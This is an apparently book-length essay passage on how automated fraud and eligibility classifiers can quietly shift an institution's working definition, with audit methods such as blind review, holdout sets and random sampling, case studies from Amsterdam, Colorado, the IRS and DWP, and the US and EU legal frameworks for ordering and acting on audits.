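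Chen and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and edited the text. For a model that reads a written policy, it would be just as useful to keep the post fixed and edit the policy. Suppose a forum forbids insults except against politicians, and someone insults a mayor. The model should allow the post under that policy and remove it once the exception is deleted. If it removes the post both times, it is applying an idea of insult that it learned in training instead of the written policy. A forum could run many such pairs whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

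These checks are becoming more important because models are also taking over the review of other systems' decisions. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), Meta is sending more of its human review requests to language models and plans to have them handle the majority of content and ad review by the end of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta has deleted by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. A second model may catch the first one's mistake, but if both misread the policy in the same way, the second will uphold the ban and Meta will record the decision as having survived an appeal.

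## How to measure whether a working definition has moved

Routine monitoring compares a classifier's outputs with the labels on file, but in a place like the claims office, those labels may be copies of the outputs.

### What accuracy checks and drift alarms miss

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, divide the monitoring of medical models into two kinds of test. One looks for changes in the data, such as patients getting older. The other looks for a drop in performance. If *M*₀ is the model's accuracy before deployment, *M*₁ is its accuracy now and *τ* is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate, the hospital should act when the evidence shows that

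*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*.

A hospital can check for changes in its patients without knowing any diagnoses, but it needs correct labels for recent cases to test the classifier's performance. Dolin and colleagues write that these labels are often late, costly or unavailable. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

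If the labels are copies of the model's flags, *M*₀ and *M*₁ are both 100%, so the difference is always zero. Standard drift detectors such as DDM and ADWIN wouldn't help, because they track the error rate on labelled cases, which is also zero. Recall and specificity (the share of honest claims that the model leaves unflagged) don't change merely because fraud becomes more common, but here they would be 100% too.

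Most institutions check at least some of the flags. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* distinguishes labels that are late from labels that are missing because of the model's decisions. Late labels make the measured error rate out of date, but if the model determines which cases get a label, the error rate can be wrong however long the institution waits. The framework fills the gaps with the model's predicted probabilities, calibrated against the labels that have arrived. That could work for a lender waiting to hear about defaults, but the claims office can't use it to check whether its labels still follow the statute, because the calibration would copy any drift in the labels.

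To detect definition drift, an institution needs some judgements that the score did not influence.

### Reviewing the same old cases again

A reference set is a fixed collection of cases that people score and review again at intervals. The claims office could set one up as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 closed claims at random, including ones the model never flagged, and remove the old scores and outcomes.
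2. Score every claim with the model now in use.
3. Give the files to ordinary caseworkers, with the score on the screen, and count how many they record as fraud.
4. Give the same files to blind reviewers, who know the statute, have never worked with the model and can't see the score.
5. Repeat the exercise with the same instructions whenever the model changes.

Suppose the office does this before and after it replaces its model.

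| Out of the same 1,000 claims | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags | 100 | 140 |
| Staff who see the score confirm as fraud | 95 | 135 |
| Blind reviewers find fraud in | 80 | 80 |

Precision has risen slightly, from 95% to 96%, according to the staff's verdicts. The blind reviewers found 80 frauds, so by their verdicts precision was at most 80% with the old model and is at most 57% with the new one. A change in claimants' honesty can't explain the 40 extra findings, because the files are the same.

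The office can then ask caseworkers who have used the new model to judge the files without seeing any scores. If they find about 95 frauds, they were deferring to the new flags, and if they find about 135, they have learned a wider standard. A count near 115 could mean that everyone learned a little or that half the staff learned a lot, so the office should look at each caseworker's results separately.

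The 95 is an imperfect baseline because staff could also see scores in the first round. Caseworkers who had also been deferring to the old model might drop below 95, perhaps to 80. An office that hasn't yet introduced a model can avoid this by having staff do the first round without scores.

Hiding the model's score is not enough to blind reviewers. Flagged claims usually have thicker files, because an investigator asked for bank statements, and reviewers will soon notice the difference. The office can remove everything that arrived after the model scored the claim, though this may also remove the evidence that proved or disproved the fraud. Reviewers may also remember files from the previous round, so it helps to give each file to a different reviewer each round. The office should compare verdicts file by file, because reviewers could find 80 frauds in both rounds but not in the same 80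 files.

A fixed set of files also becomes outdated. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) describes a similar problem with English tests for university applicants. The tests measure how well people read and write unaided, but students increasingly do both with AI, so a test score may reveal less about how they will manage at university. In the claims office, a set of claims from 2024 would contain few examples of a fraud that became common in 2026, so staff and blind reviewers could agree about every file in the set and still disagree about the new fraud. One solution is to replace a fifth of the files each year, so that consecutive sets still have 800 in common.

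The researchers who rescored old prompts with a newer version of Perspective had the model's half of this comparison, but no blind reviewers.

### Checking claims that the model did not flag

To find out how much fraud the office is missing this year, somebody has to read current claims that the model didn't flag. A reference set of old claims won't show this.

In the original example, the model flags 500 of 10,000 claims. Suppose blind reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged claims and find 16 frauds. At that rate, the model has missed about 152 frauds in all. Because this estimate is based on only 16 cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 90 to 245. If blind review also confirms 150 of the 500 flags, the model's recall is about 50%, but anything from 38% to 63% is plausible.

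The office can now compare the 500 frauds in its records with an estimate of about 302 under the written definition. If it records 700 next year and the estimate is still around 300, the working definition has widened.

Small samples are of little use when the category is rare. If a share *p* of unflagged claims are fraudulent, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no fraud is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1.6%, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in five, and the office might conclude that its model misses nothing. The office would need to sample 186 claims to bring that chance below 5%. Measuring a change takes even larger samples. If the rate of missed fraud rose from 1.6% to 2.1% from one year to the next, samples of 1,000 in each year would usually be too small to distinguish the increase from chance.

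The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits of tax returns, under its National Research Program, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Its examiners don't find everything, so it adds a statistical correction for what they miss. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the correction raised the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. The IRS had not investigated why its examiners were apparently missing so much.

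Random selection removes the model's influence over which cases people examine, but the examiners can still miss things. If the claims office's reviewers needed as large a correction as the IRS examiners, the estimate of 152 missed frauds would rise to about 290. That is outside the confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error.

GAO also reported that the IRS was piloting AI to choose returns for these audits. This might uncover more unpaid tax per audit. But the results will represent all taxpayers only if every return keeps some known chance of selection, so that the IRS can give more weight to the kinds of return it rarely picks.

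Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar programme for benefits. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) describes how a specialist team checks a sample of claims and the department applies the resulting rates to its total spending. DWP estimated that it overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of benefit spending, because of fraud and error in the financial year 2025–26.

The programme divides overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error, which Michigan's MiDAS did not do. This makes some definition drift easier to notice. If the team began to count honest mistakes as fraud, the fraud figure would rise and the claimant error figure would fall by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. A real increase in fraud would normally raise the total.

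DWP directly measures only five or six benefits each year. According to NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), it carries forward old rates for other benefits, and where it has never measured a benefit, it typically uses the rate for a similar one. A rate carried forward can't reveal drift, because nobody has checked any new claims. When DWP adjusted its methods, it restated the 2024–25 figures on the new basis so that the years could be compared.

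The team works for the department it checks, but its results regularly embarrass it. The department's accounts for 2024–25 were the 37th set on which the public auditor has qualified its opinion because of fraud and error, according to NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

### Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, more openly than most institutions do. The model was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications need an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it scored applications on 15 characteristics and flagged those above 0.56. The journalists obtained the code and had the city run their tests on data it couldn't legally hand over.

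Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The label was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

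Before using Smart Check on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' mistakes and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without good reason. By Lighthouse Reports' account, the experts checked only flagged applications, so their checks couldn't show how many bad applications the model had missed.

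Whether the original model looked harsher on Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depended on how the city calculated the error rate. Flags were wrong 40% of the time for Dutch applicants and 33% of the time for non-Dutch applicants. But the model flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, so it wrongly flagged 18% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 14% of all Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged.

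It did this by giving some training cases more weight, and in tests the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In 2023 it ran the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at picking the right ones, and was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city ended the pilot that November. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since cases worth investigating were much rarer among real applications than in the training data, but this doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

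According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, suggests how both accounts could be partly right. Enforcement staff checked the applications that the model flagged, while income support staff handled the rest and could still refer one for investigation. People therefore looked at every application, but they knew the model's conclusion from which group of applications they were handling. The city trained its staff to resist automation bias, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding the model's conclusions from them.

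Sending a random tenth of the applications through the old process would have preserved only a small comparison. A tenth is about 160 applications, and if caseworkers flagged 7% of those, the city would have had about 11 flags to judge whether caseworkers treated men and women differently. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Even a larger comparison would have measured Smart Check against caseworkers whom the city had already found to be biased, so the city would also have needed blind review to find out whether Smart Check or the caseworkers followed the rules more closely.

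### Leaving some people unscored

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving no score to a randomly chosen group, the holdout set. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can offer aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a model retrained on all the women would underestimate their risk, as in the earlier example of patients returning to hospital. Doctors decide on treatment for women in the holdout set without a score, and developers train the next version on data from those women alone.

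Developers can't get the same result by studying women who had a score but received no treatment. Doctors will have left many of them untreated because their scores were low, so the group isn't random.

Women in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, and some may develop pre-eclampsia as a result. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout set is often less ethical, because everyone then depends on a score that becomes less accurate. Under assumptions about how risks change and how errors shrink with more data, they prove that the total harm need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N* people. A population a thousand times larger would have a hundred times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person. This is a strong argument for a health service as a whole, but it is less comforting to a woman in the holdout set, who might have been better off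 with an outdated score than with none.

In the claims office, having no score is rarely a burden, since it spares an honest claimant the risk of a false flag. The ethical concern is with random checks, which may require honest people to produce bank statements although nobody suspects them. The office can reduce that burden by starting with papers it already has and by continuing to pay benefits during the check.

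Suppose the office withholds scores for a random 1,000 of its 10,000 claims. Caseworkers record fraud in 25 of these (2.5%) and in 450 of the 9,000 claims with scores (5%). The score has doubled the recorded rate, perhaps by helping staff find real fraud. To check, the office asks blind reviewers to reread the fraud findings from both groups. If they uphold 80% of the findings made without a score and 30% of those made with one, caseworkers found real fraud in 2% of the unscored claims and 1.5% of the scored ones. They wrongly recorded fraud in another 0.5% of unscored claims and 3.5% of scored ones. In this case, the score has widened the definition without catching more fraud.

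Holdout sets work best when people can establish the outcome without the score. A doctor can diagnose pre-eclampsia whether or not the woman has a score, but the office records a claim as fraud when a caseworker decides that it is. If the same caseworkers handle both groups, they may apply a standard they learned from the flags to claims without flags, and the comparison will understate the change.

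Using separate offices avoids this, but offices also differ in their claimants and managers. The best compromise is probably to introduce the model in one office after another, in random order, and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. This comparison is no longer possible once every office has the model. Switching the model off for a month would be a weaker test, because it would show whether staff defer to the model but not whether they have learned its standard.

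### Estimating the score's influence from three models

Hardt gives a much less demanding calculation, which needs only three successive versions of a model. It relies on the retraining recursion, in which each new score is an independent part plus *β* times the previous score.

Suppose successive versions give one kind of claim scores of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.612. The score first changes by −0.16 and then by −0.128. Each retraining multiplies the previous change by *β*, so

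*β* = −0.128 / −0.16 = 0.8.

The independent part is 0.74 − 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.02, and the stable score is 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10. The office would otherwise need about 18 more retrainings to get within one percentage point of the stable score.

For many kinds of claim at once, the estimate is

*β* = Σ(*f*₃ − *f*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*₁) / Σ(*f*₂ − *f*₁)²,

where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the three versions' scores for a claim, and the sums run over the same set of claims. A reference set would do. If the developers trained with a penalty *δ* on large scores, the result has to be multiplied by 1 + *δ*.

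A single figure can mislead if the score influences some groups more than others. In the earlier example of two groups, calculating each group separately from the first three scores gives the correct values, 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B. If the groups are the same size, pooling them gives 0.72, which is wrong for both.

The calculation fails when conditions change between versions. Suppose the independent part rises from 0.02 to 0.05 before the last retraining, because real fraud has increased or a new manager is stricter. The third score is then 0.642 instead of 0.612. The formula gives a *β* of about 0.61, although the true value is still 0.8, and it puts the stable score at 0.49 when it should now be 0.25. Three scores aren't enough to detect the mistake, because Hardt's formula fits any three scores that move. A fourth version would provide some check, because *β* should come out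 the same again if conditions are steady.

Once the scores stop moving, both changes are zero, so *β* is 0/0 and undefined. Shortly before that, the changes are too small to distinguish from the effects of random variation in the training data. An office that copies flags into its fraud records most needs this calculation, but it soon reaches the point where the calculation is useless.

Such an office could still measure the influence by experiment. It could lower the displayed scores of some randomly chosen claims by ten percentage points and see how much less often staff recorded fraud in them. With a *β* of 0.8, the recorded rate would fall by eight points. Lowering scores is fairer to claimants than raising them, though some real frauds might go undetected.

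Even an accurate *β* measures only how strongly the score affects the records. A high score might lead an investigator to look harder and find genuine fraud, or to treat an innocent mistake as a lie. Both raise *β*, so the office needs blind reviewers to tell them apart.

### When blind reviewers disagree

The hardest objection to answer is that the blind reviewers used in these methods may not apply the statute's definition correctly. They disagree about what a claimant intended, and their standards can also change over the years. A sceptic could say the office has only compared its staff's working definition with the reviewers'.

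Jacobs and Wallach use height to show which errors averaging can remove. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler will average out to a person's true height. The heights people report on dating websites won't average out to their true heights, because people tend to exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. Using several reviewers likewise evens out the differences between strict and lenient ones, but it won't remove a prejudice they share. The office should therefore choose reviewers from different backgrounds, for example fraud investigators and lawyers who represent claimants.

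It should also record the reviewers' disagreements, not just the majority verdict. Suppose three blind reviewers read each of the 1,000 files in the reference set, and the 80 frauds are the files that at least two of them judged fraudulent. The table divides the staff's findings by how the reviewers voted.

| Blind reviewers' votes | Files | Staff find fraud, old model | Staff find fraud, new model |
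|---|---|---|---|
| All three say fraud | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Split | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| All three say honest | 880 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 135 |

The reviewers were unanimous on 94% of the files, but mainly because most claims are plainly honest. They agreed on only half of the 120 files in which at least one of them saw fraud. But 20 of the staff's 40 extra findings are in files that all three reviewers called honest, so we can still see that the standard has moved after excluding every disputed file.

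The other 20 are in files where a lawyer could defend either verdict. Staff used to resolve half of such cases in the claimant's favour and now resolve only a sixth that way. The working definition has therefore changed, even though the office can't say that its staff have departed from the statute.

The office can control for changes in the reviewers' standards by asking one panel to judge both rounds of findings together, in random order and with the dates removed. If the panel upholds 84% of the fraud findings from the first round and 59% of those from the second, its strictness can't easily explain the difference, because the same people judged both. Panel members may have absorbed some of the newer standard, which would make them more likely to uphold the newer findings. The true change would then be larger than the measured one.

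The office can also include some files twice without telling reviewers. If reviewers reverse themselves on one file in ten, a change of that size between years means little. Using a fixed set also keeps the proportion of fraud constant. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people widened a category when examples of it became rare, and reviewers who read whatever came in that year might do the same if fraud became rarer.

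Blind review is less useful where reviewers have no written test to apply, as with Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" applications or the Border Patrol's "suspicious" journeys. Reviewers can still show that the same file would get a different verdict today than it did two years ago, but no one can say which verdict was right until the institution writes down what it was looking for.

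## Who can order an audit and act on its result

Blind reviewers can show that an office has started to record honest mistakes as fraud, but they usually can't make it stop. If the standard changed when someone installed new software, claimants may also have had no chance to object beforehand.

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that American agencies were changing policy this way without the procedure that a policy change requires. Under US administrative law, an agency that decides one person's case must give that person its reasons and a chance to answer them. An agency that makes a general rule must publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them, a procedure known as notice and comment. Software decides individual cases and sets a general rule at the same time, and agencies were often using it with neither safeguard.

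### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

In September 2004, after a pilot of only 20 days, Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) to decide who could get food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers had translated the eligibility rules into code, and by April 2007 they had put in more than 900 incorrect rules. CBMS denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in federal or state law. It also stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, against Colorado law. Other errors gave people benefits without enforcing the requirements, so college students got food stamps without working the required 20 hours a week.

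The statutes hadn't changed, so the code had become the working definition of eligibility, even though it used no score or machine learning. Eligibility workers finalised the decisions and often knew they were wrong. Some typed in fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Even so, the error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before CBMS to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. The Denver Post reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the state fixed it in March 2007.

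Citron asked the state for its decision tables and the programmers' notes, but received only the release notes that listed each correction. Her count therefore can't include mistakes that nobody had noticed. She thought the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic.

### When a new threshold is a new rule

The federal Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Courts also consider what the agency does. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission had adopted a rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. By that test, a claims office that recorded fraud for 97% of flagged claims would seem to have adopted its threshold as a rule. As with SCHUFA's credit scores,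 though, a high rate of agreement could also mean that the model was good.

Agencies don't need notice and comment for an "interpretative" rule, which only clarifies an existing one. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that they can also change an interpretation without notice and comment. But in *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), an appeals court struck down an eight-foot fence requirement that the department had presented as an interpretation, because the number was an arbitrary choice that didn't follow from the existing rule.

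The same objection applies to a score threshold, because nobody could derive a score of 0.7 by interpreting the words "knowingly making a false statement". These cases predate most learned models, so applying them to one is partly guesswork, but they suggest roughly the following.

| Change in the claims office | Would it need notice and comment? |
|---|---|
| Correcting code that contradicts the statute | No, because the office is returning to the existing rule |
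| Lowering the score at which staff open a file | Probably not, if staff then judge the file on its merits |
| Lowering the score at which benefits stop | Probably, if staff hardly ever depart from it |
| Retraining the model, with the same verdicts on a reference set | Probably not |
| Retraining the model, after which staff record late job reports as fraud | Probably, unless the statute already covers them |

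Replacing human judgement with a formula can be a rule change too. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, for whom Arkansas paid for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment. After the state adopted an algorithm, he got 32 hours, although his condition was the same. Arkansas courts blocked the algorithm because the state had not given proper public notice of the change.

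The main objection is that agencies need discretion. Notice and comment is so slow and expensive that many agencies already avoid it, and an office chasing inventive fraudsters may want to retrain its model every month. Citron concedes that translating policy into code always involves some interpretation, and that no agency could write a rule for every such choice. She would leave some decisions entirely to people, such as those where a claimant can plead extenuating circumstances. Because an official's discretion can hide prejudice as easily as code can, she would have the software prompt officials to enter their reasons.

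She also wanted vendors to publish their systems' source code. This would have exposed the limits on cancer patients in Colorado, but a learned model's code may contain nothing a lawyer could recognise as a rule. Ho, a Stanford law professor, quotes one state's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Her testing proposal is more useful for a system like that. Independent policy experts would write hypothetical cases with the correct outcomes, and the agency would run them before launch and whenever the policy changed. An agency could invite public comment on a set of these cases, then retrain the model as often as it liked, as long as every new version passed. It would have to keep some cases secret, or a vendor could build a model that passed the test and failed elsewhere.

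### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that supply "high-risk" systems and for organisations that use them. High-risk uses include credit scoring, much of law enforcement and decisions about public benefits, but not the moderation of online comments. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law.

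| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on some crime prediction |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

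Outside the public sector, a system already on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A bank could argue that retraining its credit model or moving the threshold does not change the design, so the model is still exempt.

Four of the duties bear on definition drift. If a system keeps learning after release, its supplier has to reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is unclear whether this covers a model that developers retrain once a year and release as a new version. Suppliers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. The system has to log events automatically, and the supplier has to monitor its performance for as long as it is in use. Organisations generally have to keep the logs for at least six months,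 which is much too short to reveal a standard that shifts over several years.

None of these duties expressly requires anyone to reread cases against the written definition. The closest one requires developers to state their assumptions about what the training data are supposed to measure. The claims office's supplier would have to write down that repayment orders stand for fraud, and a regulator could then ask why. But monitoring the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal drift if the labels were copies of the flags.

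*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities and credit scorers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments allow but do not require organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, and could recommend blind review in that guidance.

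### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the ban on using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The European Commission's *Recital 42* lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that aren't enough on their own for such a prediction.

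The ban comes close to forbidding police from using a score as the working definition of a suspect, because they need evidence of a crime before they can rely on the score. But it covers only predictions about people, so maps of likely burglaries fall outside it. According to Freshfields, the Commission considers that the ban also generally doesn't cover companies checking for financial irregularities in the ordinary course of business.

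The ban's reach depends largely on the word "solely". Chicago's Strategic Subject List counted people's arrests. A police force could call these verifiable facts, while a critic could answer that an arrest three years ago isn't a fact about a future shooting. A separate ban, on social scoring, can apply to benefits. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud from ethnic origin or skin colour.

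### The records an auditor needs

An auditor who arrives three years after a model's launch can only work with what the office kept.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the written definition, with dates | Whether somebody with authority changed the rule |
| Instructions to the people who labelled the training data | Whether they applied the same definition |
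| Each model version, in a form that still runs | Whether the same claim would now get a different score |
| Each threshold, with its date and the reason for it | Whether more flags mean more fraud or a lower bar |
| Overrides, with the score shown and the reason given | What evidence staff accept against a flag |
| Appeals, with the grounds and the result | What evidence the office accepts from claimants |
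| A random sample of unflagged cases | What the model misses |

Citron wanted software to generate an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind every step of a decision and the names of the staff who entered the facts. Neither CBMS nor its Texas counterpart, TIERS, had one. A claimant who lost her benefits couldn't tell whether a worker had mistyped her income or the code contained the wrong limit. Correcting her file would fix a mistyped income, but a wrong limit would affect everyone in her position.

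Audit trails help less with a learned model, because a record that a claim scored 0.83 doesn't explain the score. The office needs to keep the old model so that an auditor can run it on altered files. It also has to collect the sample of unflagged cases early, because a claimant may have thrown away her bank statements by the time an auditor asks for them.

### Secrecy, cost and self-interest

Vendors often own the code and can claim it as a trade secret. In Texas, the state itself refused a request for the data model behind TIERS, arguing that it wasn't public information. The attorney general's office agreed on the grounds that releasing it would reveal confidential client information. Citron replied that the rules and logic of a benefits system contain no client details. A state can avoid part of this problem by writing a right to inspect the system into the contract, which is easier before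 the state depends on the vendor. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), Colorado has paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30–50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update CBMS.

Security agencies have a better reason for secrecy, and Citron accepts that the code behind the No Fly List might have to stay secret. She suggests giving independent advisory boards test data that include known false matches. These tests would show how often the software confuses two people with similar names, but not whether the people on the list belong there.

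An audit can look too expensive when weighed against one person's claim, even if it would benefit many others. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), US courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing her interest and the likely reduction in errors against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to trace a faulty rule, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. If the same rule has wrongly cut off 2,000 people with that much at stake, finding it would save them $6 million in total. Citron therefore argues that courts should count the benefit to everyone the software affects.

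An agency may also not want to know whether its classifier is wrong. A claims office whose fraud total has risen by two thirds can present the increase as a success, and finding that it was wrong could mean refunding thousands of people. Mistakes in claimants' favour can be expensive too. Colorado had to repay the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Someone outside the agency should therefore choose the sample and have the right to publish the result.

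### Auditors, courts, regulators and researchers

| Who | What they can usually see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general and government auditors | Internal files, staff and samples of cases | Little beyond a public response |
| Courts | What the parties obtain through the lawsuit | Binding orders, limited to the claims before them |
| Regulators | Records that the law entitles them to demand | Repayments, fines or changes to a system |
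| Outside researchers | Published data, outputs and records released on request | Nothing |

Government auditors tend to have the best access but little power to make an agency change. Colorado's auditor found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases in the early years of the Colorado Benefits Management System. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2025) reported that, about two decades later, the state auditor found at least one error in 90% of the Medicaid letters the system sent, and that some letters both approved and denied benefits. An error in a letter makes a decision harder to challenge, even when the decision itself is correct. Chicago's Inspector General likewise documented problems with gunshot alerts and risk scores, and left it to the city to act.

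Courts have the power that auditors lack, but somebody has to sue, and the court may rule on a narrower question than whether the working definition has changed. In the watchlist case, the plaintiffs lost without the court deciding whether the list was accurate. A hearing officer in an individual appeal may also trust the computer. Citron proposes training these officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in writing how far they relied on the system's decision.

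Regulators can both inspect a system and act on what they find if the law gives them those powers. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems, explain them and preserve documents. It can bring in independent auditors and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. But its authority mainly covers systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, or that form part of very large online platforms. A benefits agency would normally answer to a national authority instead. Under the European Union's amending regulation, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through that authority.

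Outside researchers can investigate questions that an agency would prefer to avoid, sometimes with very little access. Perspective's users could measure its bias, but according to Hartmann and colleagues they couldn't trace the cause, partly because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the data. Other researchers found that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, but neither group could make Jigsaw change anything.

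Auditors, federal agencies and legislatures can achieve more together. In Texas, a 2007 audit ran six food stamp test cases through TIERS, the state's eligibility system, and four came out wrong. The federal food stamp agency had reprimanded the state that March, and the state had ended its contract with the consortium that built the system. In May, although federal law already bound the state, the legislature passed a bill requiring TIERS to comply with it.

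### Correcting the model, the staff or the definition

Suppose an audit finds that the claims office now records late job reports as fraud, although the statute requires a knowingly false statement. The office could correct the model, retrain its staff or ask for a change in the law.

Correcting the model is enough if caseworkers were only deferring to it. If they have learned the wider standard, they need retraining, followed by another blind test. Otherwise the next model will learn the same standard from their decisions. The office should also remove the affected cases from the training data or have someone relabel them.

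Most cases probably call for a correction. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that the wrong rules in benefit systems more often came from mistakes or inattention. But the audit might also lead officials to conclude that reporting a new job late does enough harm to deserve a penalty. They could then propose a new definition, explain it, take comments and set a date from which it applies. If the statute requires intent, only the legislature can remove that requirement.

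An auditor can establish that the agency's practice differs from the statute, but has no authority to decide which should change. The agency shouldn't decide alone either, because adopting its current practice as the rule might seem to spare it from admitting a mistake. A new definition would normally apply only to later claims, so the agency would still have to reopen the cases it decided under the old definition and refund anyone it had wrongly penalised.
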